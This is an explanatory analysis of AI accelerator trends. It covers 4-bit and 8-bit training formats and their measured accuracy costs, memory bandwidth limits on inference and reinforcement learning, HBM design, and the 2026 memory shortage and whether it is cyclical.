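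Dally used the square law to explain the 32-fold gain from formats, with 4× from 32 to 16 bits, another 4× from 16 to 8, and almost 4× from 8 to 4. Those steps multiply to nearly 64×. His totals, 16× in 2023 and 32× in 2026, fit better if the last halving brought only 2×. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (Nvidia, 2025) also reports that 4-bit arithmetic runs twice as fast as 8-bit on Nvidia's GB200 hardware. On the newer GB300, it runs three times as fast. Both use the same formats, so the additional gain must come from the design of the chip.

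Training benefits less than these totals suggest. Nvidia's method for sparsity starts from a trained model and sets half its weights to zero, which is too late to speed up pretraining. And a developer gets the full gain from formats only by training with the smallest numbers. Taking out sparsity and any unused halvings leaves these gains in peak speed over the 32-bit chip of 2012:

| Use of the chip | H100 | Blackwell |
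|---|---|---|
| Inference with sparsity, fewest bits | 1,000× | 5,000× |
| Training at 4 bits | – | 2,500× |
| Training at 8 bits | 500× | 1,250× |
| Training at 16 bits | 250× | 625× |

### How training works at 16, 8 and 4 bits

Most of the arithmetic in training is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. A typical layer needs three such multiplications for every batch of data. In the forward pass, the chip multiplies the layer's inputs by its weights (the model's adjustable numbers) to get its outputs. In the backward pass, it does one multiplication to compute gradients for the inputs and another to compute gradients for the weights. Gradients give the direction and strength of the changes that would reduce the error. Low-precision training rounds the numbers that go into these three multiplications and keeps more bits almost everywhere else.

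The main precaution when training at 16 bits is to keep a 32-bit master copy of the weights. Each training step changes a weight very little, and rounding to 16 bits can erase the change. For example, BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 rounds back to 1, however many times the addition is repeated. The master copy accumulates these small changes, and the software makes a fresh 16-bit copy from it for the multiplications.

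The 8-bit format in the table can't hold anything above 448, and it rounds very small gradients to zero. The software therefore divides numbers by a shared scale factor before rounding them and multiplies by it afterwards. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed with DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 that 8-bit training works for a very large model. Nvidia's 8-bit baseline follows DeepSeek's method. Each block of 128 × 128 weights has its own scale factor, and so does each run of 128 inputs or gradients, so an unusually large number reduces precision only for the numbers that share its scale factor.

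At 4 bits, the blocks have to be much smaller. Nvidia's NVFP4 format gives each block of 16 numbers an 8-bit scale factor, chosen so that dividing by it turns the largest number into 6, the top of the 4-bit range. If the largest number in a block is 0.03, the scale factor is 0.005. A neighbour of 0.011 becomes 2.2, rounds to 2 and is converted back to 0.010, while one of 0.001 becomes 0.2 and rounds to zero. MXFP4, an open standard, uses blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scale factors, which leaves part of the range unused.

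Rounding to the nearest value would turn small gradients into zero every time. Stochastic rounding instead rounds up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the original number. For example, 2.2 becomes 2 with 80% probability and 3 with 20% probability. Nvidia uses stochastic rounding only for gradients, because the added randomness does more harm than good in the forward pass.

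Outliers can also push the other numbers in their block towards zero. Before computing the weight gradients, the software applies a Hadamard transform, which adds and subtracts the numbers in each small group in a set pattern to spread any outlier over the whole group. It applies the transform to both matrices being multiplied, so the two transforms cancel out in the product.

Some layers still need more bits. When Nvidia used 4 bits for every linear layer (the layers that multiply matrices), training diverged, meaning the loss rose instead of falling. Nvidia recommends keeping about 15% of these layers at higher precision, mostly at the end of the model.

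### What the 4-bit experiments found

In its 2025 study, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), once at 8 bits and once mostly at 4. The 4-bit model's loss stayed less than 1% above the 8-bit model's for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly over 1.5% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the 8-bit model 62.62%. The 4-bit model did worse at coding, scoring 55.9% against 59.1% on one test, though Nvidia suspects that this difference was noise.

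In a later and much larger run, Nvidia pretrained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens at 4 bits. The model has 550 billion parameters, of which 55 billion are active for any one token. Training it took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. At three points in the run, Nvidia branched off a copy and continued training it at 16 bits. On average, the copies' loss was lower than the 4-bit model's by less than 0.4%. A model trained at 16 bits from the start might have done better than these copies, so the true gap could be larger.

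The run also diverged twice. The loss began to rise after about 8 trillion tokens because Nvidia had started adding up the output layer's gradients in 16 bits instead of 32 to speed up communication. Going back to 32 bits fixed the problem. The second divergence came at around 16 trillion tokens, and Nvidia never found the cause. Switching the whole model to 16 bits didn't help, which counts against 4-bit arithmetic as the immediate cause but doesn't rule out damage from the earlier 4-bit training. Nvidia began lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) early and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens.

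Better recipes have narrowed the gap between 4-bit and 16-bit training, but they still need to keep some layers at higher precision. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best published techniques and trained models with 8 and 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. The losses ended less than 1.2% and 0.81% above those of 16-bit training, which was 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points better than Nvidia's 2025 recipe. With every layer at 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model still diverged after more than 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the recipes didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first.

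Short experiments are therefore weak evidence about long runs. In *Training an MoE LLM in MXFP4* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues at AMD trained a 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and needed 5% more steps to reach a target loss than at 16 bits. Without their correction for weights that keep flipping between two 4-bit values, they needed 20% more steps. But the run covered only about 2 billion tokens, and they checked the loss every 768 steps, so the 5% difference is a single interval between checks. Their chips only simulated 4-bit arithmetic, so they couldn't measure any gain in speed.

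Researchers also don't agree on a recipe for 4-bit training. In *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B took 8–9% more tokens to reach its target with the best 4-bit methods. When all three multiplications ran at 4 bits, training failed to converge with either stochastic rounding or a randomised Hadamard transform alone, both of which Nvidia's recipe includes.

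The gain in speed is smaller than peak rates suggest. If 15% of the matrix arithmetic stays at 16 bits and the rest runs four times as fast at 4 bits, training takes 0.15 + 0.85/4 = 0.36 of the original time, a speedup of 2.8× instead of 4×. Training at 8 bits throughout would already give 2×, so going from 8 bits to 4 gives a further speedup of about 1.4×, or 1.3× if the 4-bit run needs 8% more tokens. Running the remaining 15% at 8 bits instead of 16 would raise the 1.4× to about 1.7×. Inference also falls short of the peak. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports 2.43 times as much output at 4 bits as at 16, while the larger model kept 99.62% of its accuracy on the median benchmark.

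### Do larger training runs need more bits?

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, extended them to precision by training 465 small models at 3 to 16 bits. They found that using fewer bits has the same effect as making the model smaller:

effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))³

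Here N is the number of parameters, P the number of bits and γ a constant fitted to the experiments. Removing bits does almost no harm at first, but much more as P gets small. Because the compute needed falls in proportion to P, there is a tradeoff, and the paper estimates that the best value is 7 to 8 bits whatever the compute budget. Below 4 bits, a model would have to be more than four times larger to perform as well, which cancels the saving in compute from using a quarter of the bits.

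They fitted this law on integer formats, and block scaling has since made 4-bit training work better than the law predicts. Later work points to a different problem, which gets worse with scale. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that, at low precision, training on more than a certain amount of data makes the model worse. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) fits a law to 375 runs and finds that part of the error from 4-bit arithmetic doesn't shrink as models and datasets grow.

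They illustrate the cause with a single weight whose ideal value is 0.25, in a format that allows only 0 and 1. When the rounded weight is 0, each update pushes the master copy up a little. When the rounded weight is 1, each update pushes the master copy down three times as far. The rounded weight therefore spends one step in four at 1, however long training lasts, although staying at 0 would give a lower loss.

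An error that never shrinks matters more in a large run. Suppose 4-bit arithmetic speeds up training enough to cut the avoidable part of the loss by 5%, but adds a lasting error of 0.01. If the avoidable loss is 0.5, the extra training lowers it by 0.025, which outweighs the error. In a much larger run with an avoidable loss of 0.1, the reduction is only 0.005, which is less than the 0.01 the error still adds.

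Kim and colleagues calculate when 8-bit arithmetic becomes a better choice than 4-bit, assuming that 4-bit runs three times as fast as 16-bit and 8-bit runs 1.8 times as fast. 8-bit is better for the forward pass above roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, and for the backward pass as well above about 5 × 10²² FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B took 800 times as much compute as the higher figure, so this law implies that no frontier developer should pretrain mainly at 4 bits.

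That extrapolates a long way from models with fewer than a billion parameters, trained without AMD's correction for flipping weights. Nemotron 3 Ultra used more than 100 times the higher figure, and its gap was smaller than those Nvidia had seen in smaller models. This is encouraging, but it doesn't refute the law. In a run of that size, even a gap of 0.4% could outweigh the time saved.

One compromise is to run the backward pass at 4 bits and the forward pass, which is more sensitive to low precision, at 8. In a 430-million-parameter model, Kim and colleagues found that 4-bit arithmetic raised the loss by 0.94–1.22% when used only in the forward pass, and by 0.32–0.72% when used only in the backward pass. The backward pass accounts for two-thirds of the FLOP, so at peak rates this compromise would be 1.5 times as fast as using 8 bits throughout.

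### Do frontier laboratories train at 4 bits?

Nvidia pretrains its own open models with 4-bit numbers, but it also sells the 4-bit hardware, so adoption by a customer would be stronger evidence. DeepSeek is more cautious and introduces 4-bit weights only after pretraining, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so that the model adapts to the rounding before release. The software rounds most of the weights to 4 bits, then converts them to 8 bits for the training arithmetic. The model uses 4-bit weights directly only when generating attempts for reinforcement learning and when serving users.

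OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep such details private. Whether any of them pretrains its largest models at 4 bits is not publicly established.

### How many halvings are left?

Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. Only two remain, from 4 to 2 and from 2 to 1, and a 1-bit number can represent only a sign. If each halving doubled a chip's speed, the two together would make it four times as fast, which is two years of growth at the pace in Dally's 2023 slides.

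The real gain would probably be smaller. An NVFP4 number takes up 4.5 bits because of its scale factors. With the same scale factors, a 2-bit number would take up 2.5 bits and a 1-bit number 1.5, so going from 4-bit to 1-bit numbers would shrink the data threefold instead of fourfold. Simplifying the multiplier further would also save little, since two FP4 numbers have only two digits each to multiply. Adding up the results takes more energy. In Dally's slides, a 32-bit floating-point addition takes 0.9 picojoules and an 8-bit multiplication takes 0.2.

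Researchers have already trained models whose weights take only two or three values. Kumar and colleagues point out that this doesn't reduce the compute needed for training if the numbers multiplied by those weights stay at high precision.

Lowering precision can therefore bring only a limited gain, and forecasts already count part of it. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 GW for the largest training run of 2030 assumes the move from 16 to 8 bits. If training at 4 bits were 1.4 times as efficient as training at 8, the estimate would fall to about 4.3 GW. After that, the number of bits could be halved at most twice more, to 2 and then 1.

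Dally is more optimistic. Asked in 2026 what would come after 4 bits, he said the next step would be harder than the earlier ones but saw room for several more doublings. He noted that even one bit isn't the limit, because arithmetic coding, a compression method, can store a symbol in less than one bit on average. This works when most symbols are easy to predict, for instance because they are zeros. It would save storage and data movement, but a chip would normally have to decode the numbers before multiplying them.

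Better number formats improve accuracy at a given number of bits, which can make that number usable, but the speedup still comes from using fewer bits. One technique is to clip the few largest values in a block so that the representable values can be closer together where most of the data is. Dally says this makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. The choice of scale factors also matters. In Nvidia's 2025 study, an 8-billion-parameter model needed 36% more tokens with MXFP4 to reach the same loss as with NVFP4.

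Logarithmic numbers are a more radical change. They store a sign and an exponent that can be fractional, so neighbouring values always differ by the same ratio. With 4 bits, their worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for a similar floating-point format and 33% for integers. Multiplying two of them only requires adding their exponents. Adding them is harder because the chip must first convert them to ordinary numbers, though it can sum thousands of products in a few groups and convert once at the end. Dally admits the idea hasn't caught on because floating-point numbers are almost as good.

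Sparsity, which means skipping weights that are zero, might offer another doubling in speed. Nvidia's chips can skip two weights in every four if both are zero, and skipping three in four would halve the work again. Many trained models would still work with more zeros if the zeros could fall in irregular positions. Dally spent four or five years looking for an efficient way to skip irregularly placed zeros before settling for the fixed pattern. Pretraining would benefit only if developers could choose the zeros before training the weights.

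Specialised circuits appear to have the most room for further efficiency gains. An experimental Nvidia chip for 4-bit inference performs 95.6 trillion operations a second per watt, about ten times the figure Dally gives for the H100 at 8 bits. But in that test, half of the input numbers were zeros and the chip ran at only 0.46 volts. Switching energy scales with the square of the voltage, so it was about a fifth of what it would be at the chip's maximum of 1.05 volts, but the clock was also much slower. The chip covers 0.15 square millimetres and can't train a model, so a full-size training accelerator would keep only part of the tenfold advantage.

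## Can memory keep up with arithmetic?

Accelerators' arithmetic speed has long grown faster than their memory speed. Using fewer bits per number has hidden part of this gap, because it speeds up memory as well as arithmetic. An accelerator that waits for data costs just as much but does less work. How often it waits depends mainly on what the developer uses it for.

### The roofline model

The arithmetic intensity of a task is the number of FLOP it needs for each byte moved from memory. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes a chip can move each second. In 2009 Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson combined the two in the roofline model:

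FLOP/s achieved = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, speed rises with intensity until it reaches the chip's peak and then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. The model assumes that the chip fetches the next numbers while it works on the current ones. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies the same idea to time, where a job takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data movement.

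A layer with 16,000 inputs and 16,000 outputs has 256 million weights, which fill 512 megabytes at 16 bits each. To process one token, the chip reads every weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 FLOP per byte. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second, so it would perform about 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, or about 0.3% of its peak.

With 8,000 tokens, the chip can read each weight once and use it 8,000 times. Moving the inputs and outputs adds another 512 megabytes, and the intensity comes to about 4,000 FLOP per byte. At that intensity, memory bandwidth no longer limits the H100.

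Dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its bandwidth gives the intensity needed to keep it busy. The table uses Nvidia's specifications without sparsity. GB200 and GB300 are two versions of Blackwell, and Rubin is the next generation. Nvidia gives Rubin's 4-bit speed as 50 quadrillion FLOP/s (PFLOP/s).

| Chip and format | Peak (PFLOP/s) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | FLOP needed per byte | FLOP needed per number |
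|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 0.99 | 3.35 | 300 | 590 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1.98 | 3.35 | 590 | 590 |
| GB200, 8-bit | 5 | 8 | 625 | 625 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 10 | 8 | 1,250 | 625 |
| GB300, 4-bit | 15 | 8 | 1,875 | 940 |
| Rubin, 8-bit | 17.5 | 22 | 800 | 800 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 50 | 22 | 2,270 | 1,140 |

The last column is the FLOP per byte multiplied by the size of each number, which is 2 bytes at 16 bits, 1 byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. From an H100 at 16 bits to a GB200 at 4 bits, the FLOP needed per byte rose more than fourfold because arithmetic sped up more than memory, but the FLOP needed per number rose by only 6% because each number was a quarter of the size.

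The later GB300 and Rubin chips use 4-bit numbers, as the GB200 does, so they gained nothing from smaller numbers, and the FLOP needed per number nearly doubled, from 625 for the GB200 to 1,140 for Rubin. The Rubin figure is based on its inference speed of 50 PFLOP/s. At the 35 PFLOP/s Nvidia gives for 4-bit training, the figure falls to 800, which is still above the GB200's. The bits per number can be halved at most twice more, so chip makers will have to close most of any further gap with faster memory.

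### Pretraining rarely waits for memory

Each weight is used in two operations per token, so the smallest batch that keeps the chip from waiting on memory is roughly half the number in the last column. That is about 300 tokens for an H100 and about 570 for Rubin at its 4-bit inference speed. Pretraining batches contain millions of tokens, so even when they are divided among thousands of chips, the large matrix multiplications usually do plenty of arithmetic for each byte they read.

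Other steps in pretraining have low intensity at any batch size. Adding two tables of numbers, for example, takes one operation for every three numbers moved. Software reduces this data movement by merging such steps with neighbouring multiplications, so that the numbers stay on the chip. Updating the weights also moves a lot of data for little arithmetic, but it happens only once per batch, however many tokens the batch contains.

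Mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. Their layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. If each token uses one expert in 50, a batch of 8,000 tokens gives each expert only 160. At 16 bits, the intensity then falls from about 4,000 to about 160 FLOP per byte, half of what an H100 needs. Developers can combine tokens from many chips to give each expert a full batch, but this adds traffic to the links between chips.

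Memory also has to be big enough. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, a 32-bit master copy of them, the gradients, and running averages of past gradients. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B therefore needs about 6.5 terabytes (TB), or about 80 times the 80 gigabytes (GB) on an H100. This is consistent with an estimate quoted by Scientific American that the memory close to a chip is one or two orders of magnitude smaller than growing models require. Splitting the model over many chips provides enough memory, but again requires more communication.

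### Why generating text is different

A model answers a request in two stages. In prefill it processes all the tokens of the prompt at once, which has high intensity for the same reason that pretraining does. In decoding it generates the answer one token at a time, and it has to finish each token before starting the next, so each step has to read the weights again.

Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. At 4 bits the weights take up 500 GB, and the rack can read 576 TB a second, so reading all the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. For a single user, the arithmetic for one token would take less than a thousandth of that time.

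Batching requests lets one pass through the weights produce a token for every user in the batch. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports a test of this on a Rubin system. With five requests at a time, the system generated 804 tokens a second in total. With 1,536, it generated 48,929, or 61 times as many. But each user's rate fell from 161 tokens a second to 32, and the wait for a first token, at the slow end of the range, grew from 0.2 to 9.2 seconds.

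Batching can't share reads of the KV cache among users, because each user has a separate cache and the chips read all of it at each step. The cache stores a record of the text so far, so the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. In Epoch AI's example, a cache for about 8,500 tokens takes up 278 megabytes, so the caches of 1,800 users are together as large as the weights. At 128,000 tokens each, the caches of about 120 users are that large. Epoch AI found that decoding stayed limited by bandwidth at every batch size.

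The company running the model can put the idle arithmetic circuits to use. Epoch AI describes three ways of doing so:

- In chunked prefill, the chips process new prompts while they wait for data to decode older requests.
- In speculative decoding, a small model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass through its weights. This roughly triples the speed of decoding.
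- Kimi K2.6 stores its KV cache in compressed form. This about quadruples the arithmetic in the attention layers, which look back over earlier text, but greatly reduces the bytes read.

For requests with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, chunked prefill alone makes arithmetic the limit once the rack serves more than about 870 users at a time. That assumes the chips reach their peak arithmetic and bandwidth. When Epoch AI compared its formula with 111 real test runs, the chips achieved about 65% of their peak arithmetic but only 30% of their peak bandwidth. The bandwidth figure also includes the effect of communication delays between chips. With those efficiencies, the threshold rises to about 4,500 users, and adding speculative decoding lowers it to about 550. So a busy service with medium-length prompts can be limited by arithmetic rather than memory.

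AI agents need more from memory. An agent may call a tool, read the result and continue, dozens of times in one session. SemiAnalysis, which tests AI hardware, says this traffic has long contexts and reuses most of the earlier prefill. Reuse removes much of the arithmetic, but the chips must still read the long cache for every new token. The caches also take up space while agents wait for their tools, so operators move some caches to slower memory.

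*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for agents, predicts that these differences will lead to more specialised chips, and cites Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example. Nvidia announced it as a chip for prefill that uses cheaper memory than HBM, since prefill is limited by arithmetic and gains little from expensive bandwidth.

### Reinforcement learning inherits the problem

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from attempts that it generates by ordinary decoding, with the same low arithmetic intensity. A laboratory that moves compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning therefore depends more on memory bandwidth, even if its total FLOP doesn't change.

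Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training on it takes about 6, because the backward pass adds two multiplications to the one in the forward pass. If the developer trains on every token once, generation makes up a quarter of the arithmetic, but it can take up most of the time. Suppose, as an invented example, that training reaches 40% of the chips' peak and generation 5%:

| | Training | Generation | Total time |
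|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 / 0.40 = 15 | 2 / 0.05 = 40 | 55 |
| Peak FLOP/s doubles | 7.5 | 40 | 47.5 |
| Bandwidth doubles | 15 | 20 | 35 |

Doubling the arithmetic speed makes the whole cycle only 1.16 times as fast, while doubling the bandwidth makes it almost 1.6 times as fast. Developers who throw away many attempts without training on them would gain even more from more bandwidth.

Developers can use very large batches in reinforcement learning because, unlike when serving customers, nobody is waiting for an individual attempt. But attempts vary in length, and as the short ones finish, the batch shrinks until the chips are reading all the weights for a handful of long ones. Developers can fill the gaps with new attempts, though some of those then come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Storing each weight in fewer bits also helps, which is why DeepSeek-V4 generates its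 attempts directly from 4-bit weights.

### How HBM gets its bandwidth

DRAM, the standard main memory of computers, stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. It is cheap and dense, but ordinary DRAM modules are too slow for an accelerator. SRAM, the memory built into processors, is very fast but takes up far more space per bit. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a compromise between the two, as SemiAnalysis's *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains.

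An HBM stack is a pile of thin DRAM chips on a base chip, with vertical wires running through the silicon. The stack sits beside the accelerator in the same package, on a layer of very fine wiring. Because the distance is so short, the package can hold many more connections than a circuit board. Each DRAM chip also contains many banks, sections that it can read in parallel. According to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation* (2026), a chip of HBM3E, the version in Blackwell, can deliver 256 GB a second. A chip of DDR5, the current standard for PCs and servers, delivers about 8 GB a second.

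The bandwidth of a stack is simple to calculate:

bandwidth = data connections × bits per second on each connection ÷ 8

An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections. Micron, one of the three main makers of HBM, gives a bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s for its HBM3E stack, which requires about 9.4 gigabits a second on each connection. HBM4 doubles the connections to 2,048, so its published standard reaches 2 TB/s with only 8 gigabits a second on each. At that speed, the whole improvement comes from the extra connections. According to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), HBM4 also doubles the banks on each chip, from 128 to 256, so that the DRAM can supply enough data to fill the wider connection.

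Nvidia wanted more than the standard. Dividing each accelerator's bandwidth by its stacks and connections shows where the gains came from:

| | H100 | GB200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Data connections per stack | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Gigabits per second on each | 5.2 | 7.8 | 10.7 |
| Total bandwidth (TB/s) | 3.35 | 8 | 22 |

From the GB200 to Rubin, memory bandwidth rose 2.75-fold. Doubling the width of the memory interface contributed a factor of 2, and faster signals contributed a factor of about 1.4. Widening the interface is easier while there is room, because faster signals are harder to transmit reliably and use more power. But every added connection needs space along the edge of the processor, and every added memory stack needs a larger package.

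Heat is another limit. Micron says the bottom layers of a stack produce the most heat, which has to travel up through all the others to reach the cooler on top (TrendForce, *Micron Warns AI Memory Wall Worsens*, 2026). Stacks have grown from 4 layers to 16 and may pass 20, according to 황 (2026), in *마이크론 "AI 성능 병목은 메모리⋯연산 속도 못 따라가는 HBM*. Taller stacks add capacity but make the bottom layers harder to cool. Micron is working on liquid cooling and on bonding the layers more closely so that heat can pass through them more easily. These limits make each step more expensive, but none is like the leakage that ended Dennard scaling, which no design change could get around.

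### Is memory falling behind?

Raghu Sreeramaneni, an HBM designer at Micron, said in August 2026 that accelerators' arithmetic triples roughly every two years while HBM bandwidth less than doubles. He expects the gap to get worse. *Total Recall*, from the investment bank William Blair, gives a similar history. Over two decades, arithmetic grew threefold and DRAM bandwidth 1.6-fold every two years, leaving a gap of more than 600 to 1. Those rates compound to a gap of more than 500 to 1 in 20 years, roughly consistent with that figure.

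Epoch AI's estimates, however, suggest that total memory bandwidth is growing faster than total computing capacity. The combined bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has reached about 70 million TB/s and is growing 4.1-fold a year, while total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year over the same period.

| What grew | Arithmetic per year | Memory bandwidth per year |
|---|---|---|
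| William Blair, two decades | 1.7× | 1.3× (DRAM) |
| TrendForce, reporting Micron | 1.7× | less than 1.4× (HBM) |
| One chip, H100 to Rubin, at 8 bits | 1.7× | 1.6× |
| Epoch AI, all AI chips shipped | 3.3× | 4.1× |

Much of the difference comes from what each source counts. Micron and William Blair describe the technology, while Epoch AI multiplies each chip's bandwidth by the number shipped. If a company sells three times as many identical chips, total bandwidth triples, but each chip still gets its data no faster. The growth in the third row, which takes the generations as four years apart, comes from both faster HBM stacks and more of them per chip. A single stack became about four times as fast between the H100 and Rubin, or roughly twice as fast every two years, which is close to Micron's rate. Nvidia also fitted eight stacks instead of five.

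Sales volume can't explain why total bandwidth grew faster than total arithmetic, since selling more chips raises both. Buyers must have moved towards chips with more bandwidth per FLOP/s. Nvidia's H200, for example, has the same peak arithmetic as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth. Epoch AI estimates that the H200's share of shipments of that generation rose from about 5% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 85% in the first quarter of 2025. Such a switch stops raising the average once nearly everyone has made it. The trend can then continue only if the next chips offer still more bandwidth per FLOP/s, but at 8-bit precision Rubin offers less than the GB200.

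More recent figures also support the optimists' view. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Epoch AI researcher Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit arithmetic. He measures the capacity to run agents with an index that takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s, which he describes in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). The growth can't be attributed to bandwidth alone, and the estimate covers a single year in which buyers were moving to new chips. But it is strong evidence that chip makers have responded to the bottleneck, because the capacity to run agents should have grown more slowly than arithmetic if memory had been holding agents back more every year.

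Memory technology has improved more slowly than arithmetic over the long run. Designers have so far kept this gap from becoming the main limit on performance by storing numbers in fewer bits, adding memory stacks and widening the connections to them. Two of these methods need more memory per accelerator, so they ease the speed problem but make memory supply a problem instead.

### The long fall in the cost of memory

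For decades DRAM makers packed more bits onto each wafer (the disc of silicon from which they cut the chips), which lowered the cost of each bit. The retail price of a gigabyte fell by roughly a third every year, from around $1,000 in 2000 to between $10 and $20 in 2010. Over the next 15 years it fell by an average of less than a tenth a year. Tom's Hardware reports that a common 32 GB kit cost $110 to $140 in the summer of 2025, or about $4 per gigabyte.

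The capacitors are the main reason. Each has to hold enough charge for the chip to distinguish a 1 from a 0, so it can't simply shrink with everything else. Manufacturers have kept the charge up by making capacitors taller as they got narrower, and they are now so tall and thin that shrinking them further is difficult. This slowdown began well before the AI boom. It is a full trend break, but it attracted little notice because memory was a modest part of a computer's cost.

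HBM3E needs about three times the wafer area of DDR5 for the same capacity, according to Sreeramaneni, who said the ratio grows with each generation. HBM's extra banks, wiring, power delivery and vertical connections all take up area. Stacking also wastes some good chips, because one faulty layer can spoil a stack. If a manufacturer making only DDR5 moves 10% of its wafers to HBM at that ratio, it gains only a third as many bits of HBM as it loses of DDR5, so its total output falls by almost 7%.

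Manufacturers switch to HBM because it earns more per wafer. HBM sells for about five times the price of DDR5 per bit, according to Tom's Hardware, so a wafer of HBM brings in about 1.7 times as much as a wafer of DDR5, before the added cost of stacking.

### The shortage of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips used more than 90% of HBM production in 2025. AI companies therefore can't get much more by outbidding other users. They need new factories, or wafers that would otherwise become memory for PCs, phones and ordinary servers.

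The contract prices those other buyers pay for conventional DRAM rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, by 58–63% in the second and by 13–18% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware. Together, these increases raised prices about 3.4- to 3.8-fold in nine months. By August the 32 GB kit cost around $392, or $12 per gigabyte, which is about the retail price in 2010. Tom's Hardware attributes the smaller third-quarter rise to electronics makers reaching the limit of what they could pass on to customers, not to better supply.

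Memory has also become the largest part of an accelerator's cost. Somala (2026), in *Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs*, estimates that HBM rose from 52% to 63% of component spending between early 2024 and late 2025, while processors stayed at about 13%. The four designers in his sample, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, spent $12 billion on HBM in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025. At a 63% share, a 50% rise in HBM prices would raise component costs by almost a third. The price of a finished accelerator would rise by less, since it also includes the designer's profit.

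Sellers expect the shortage to last. Micron executives see little meaningful new supply before 2028 (Liang 2026, *Micron*). In October 2026 SK Hynix, the South Korean company that supplies HBM to Nvidia, said the shortage could persist through 2030. The company has long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*).

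Both companies gain if customers believe their forecasts, because a buyer who fears years of scarcity will sign a long contract at a high price. The agreements are better evidence, since customers have committed to them. But they cover only two of the years to 2030 and leave up to half of SK Hynix's capacity in those years uncommitted.

### A trend break or another cycle?

The memory industry has gone through many booms and busts. When prices are high, every manufacturer builds new factories, which take years to reach full output. By then, the whole industry has expanded and demand may have weakened. The owner of a finished factory does better to run it at almost any price above the cost of materials and power than to leave it idle, so prices can fall a long way.

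The conditions for a repeat are in place. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* reports that Micron expected a gross margin of about 86% for the following quarter, meaning that memory that sells for $100 costs Micron about $14 to make. At a gross margin of 40%, the same memory would sell for $23. Most of the current price therefore reflects scarcity, and prices could fall by three-quarters without any drop in production costs.

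Manufacturers also have the money to build more capacity. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won (about $62 billion) in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity in 2026, up from about 30 trillion in 2025. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, lists future overcapacity among the risks. Ganglani reports that by late October SK Hynix's shares had fallen by just over half from their mid-2026 peak, largely because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

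But demand for AI is growing unusually fast. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, was growing about tenfold a year, while the world's capacity to generate them at a fixed model size was growing 3.4-fold. The comparison is loose because token counts don't adjust for model size. A large gap between demand and supply also can't widen indefinitely, because rising prices push users towards smaller models. HBM is also using more wafers, so a given amount of new factory space adds fewer bits than it would have in earlier booms.

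Cutress (2026) asked Praveen Vaidyanathan, who runs Micron's cloud memory products, this question in *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory*. Vaidyanathan said that history suggests a cycle but that nobody will be sure for another three years, according to the Chinese translation in 半导体行业观察's *美光高管对存储的最新研判* (2026). He also said that suppliers could not have predicted the surge in demand when new models were arriving every three months. This mismatch between fast-changing demand and slow construction has caused memory cycles before.

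The price spike looks mostly cyclical. Margins are too high for production costs to explain it, and they give manufacturers a strong reason to expand production. But a glut would not restore the old rate of improvement. Even if prices fell by two-thirds from their August 2026 level, they would only return to $4 per gigabyte, about where they were in 2025 after 15 years of slow progress.

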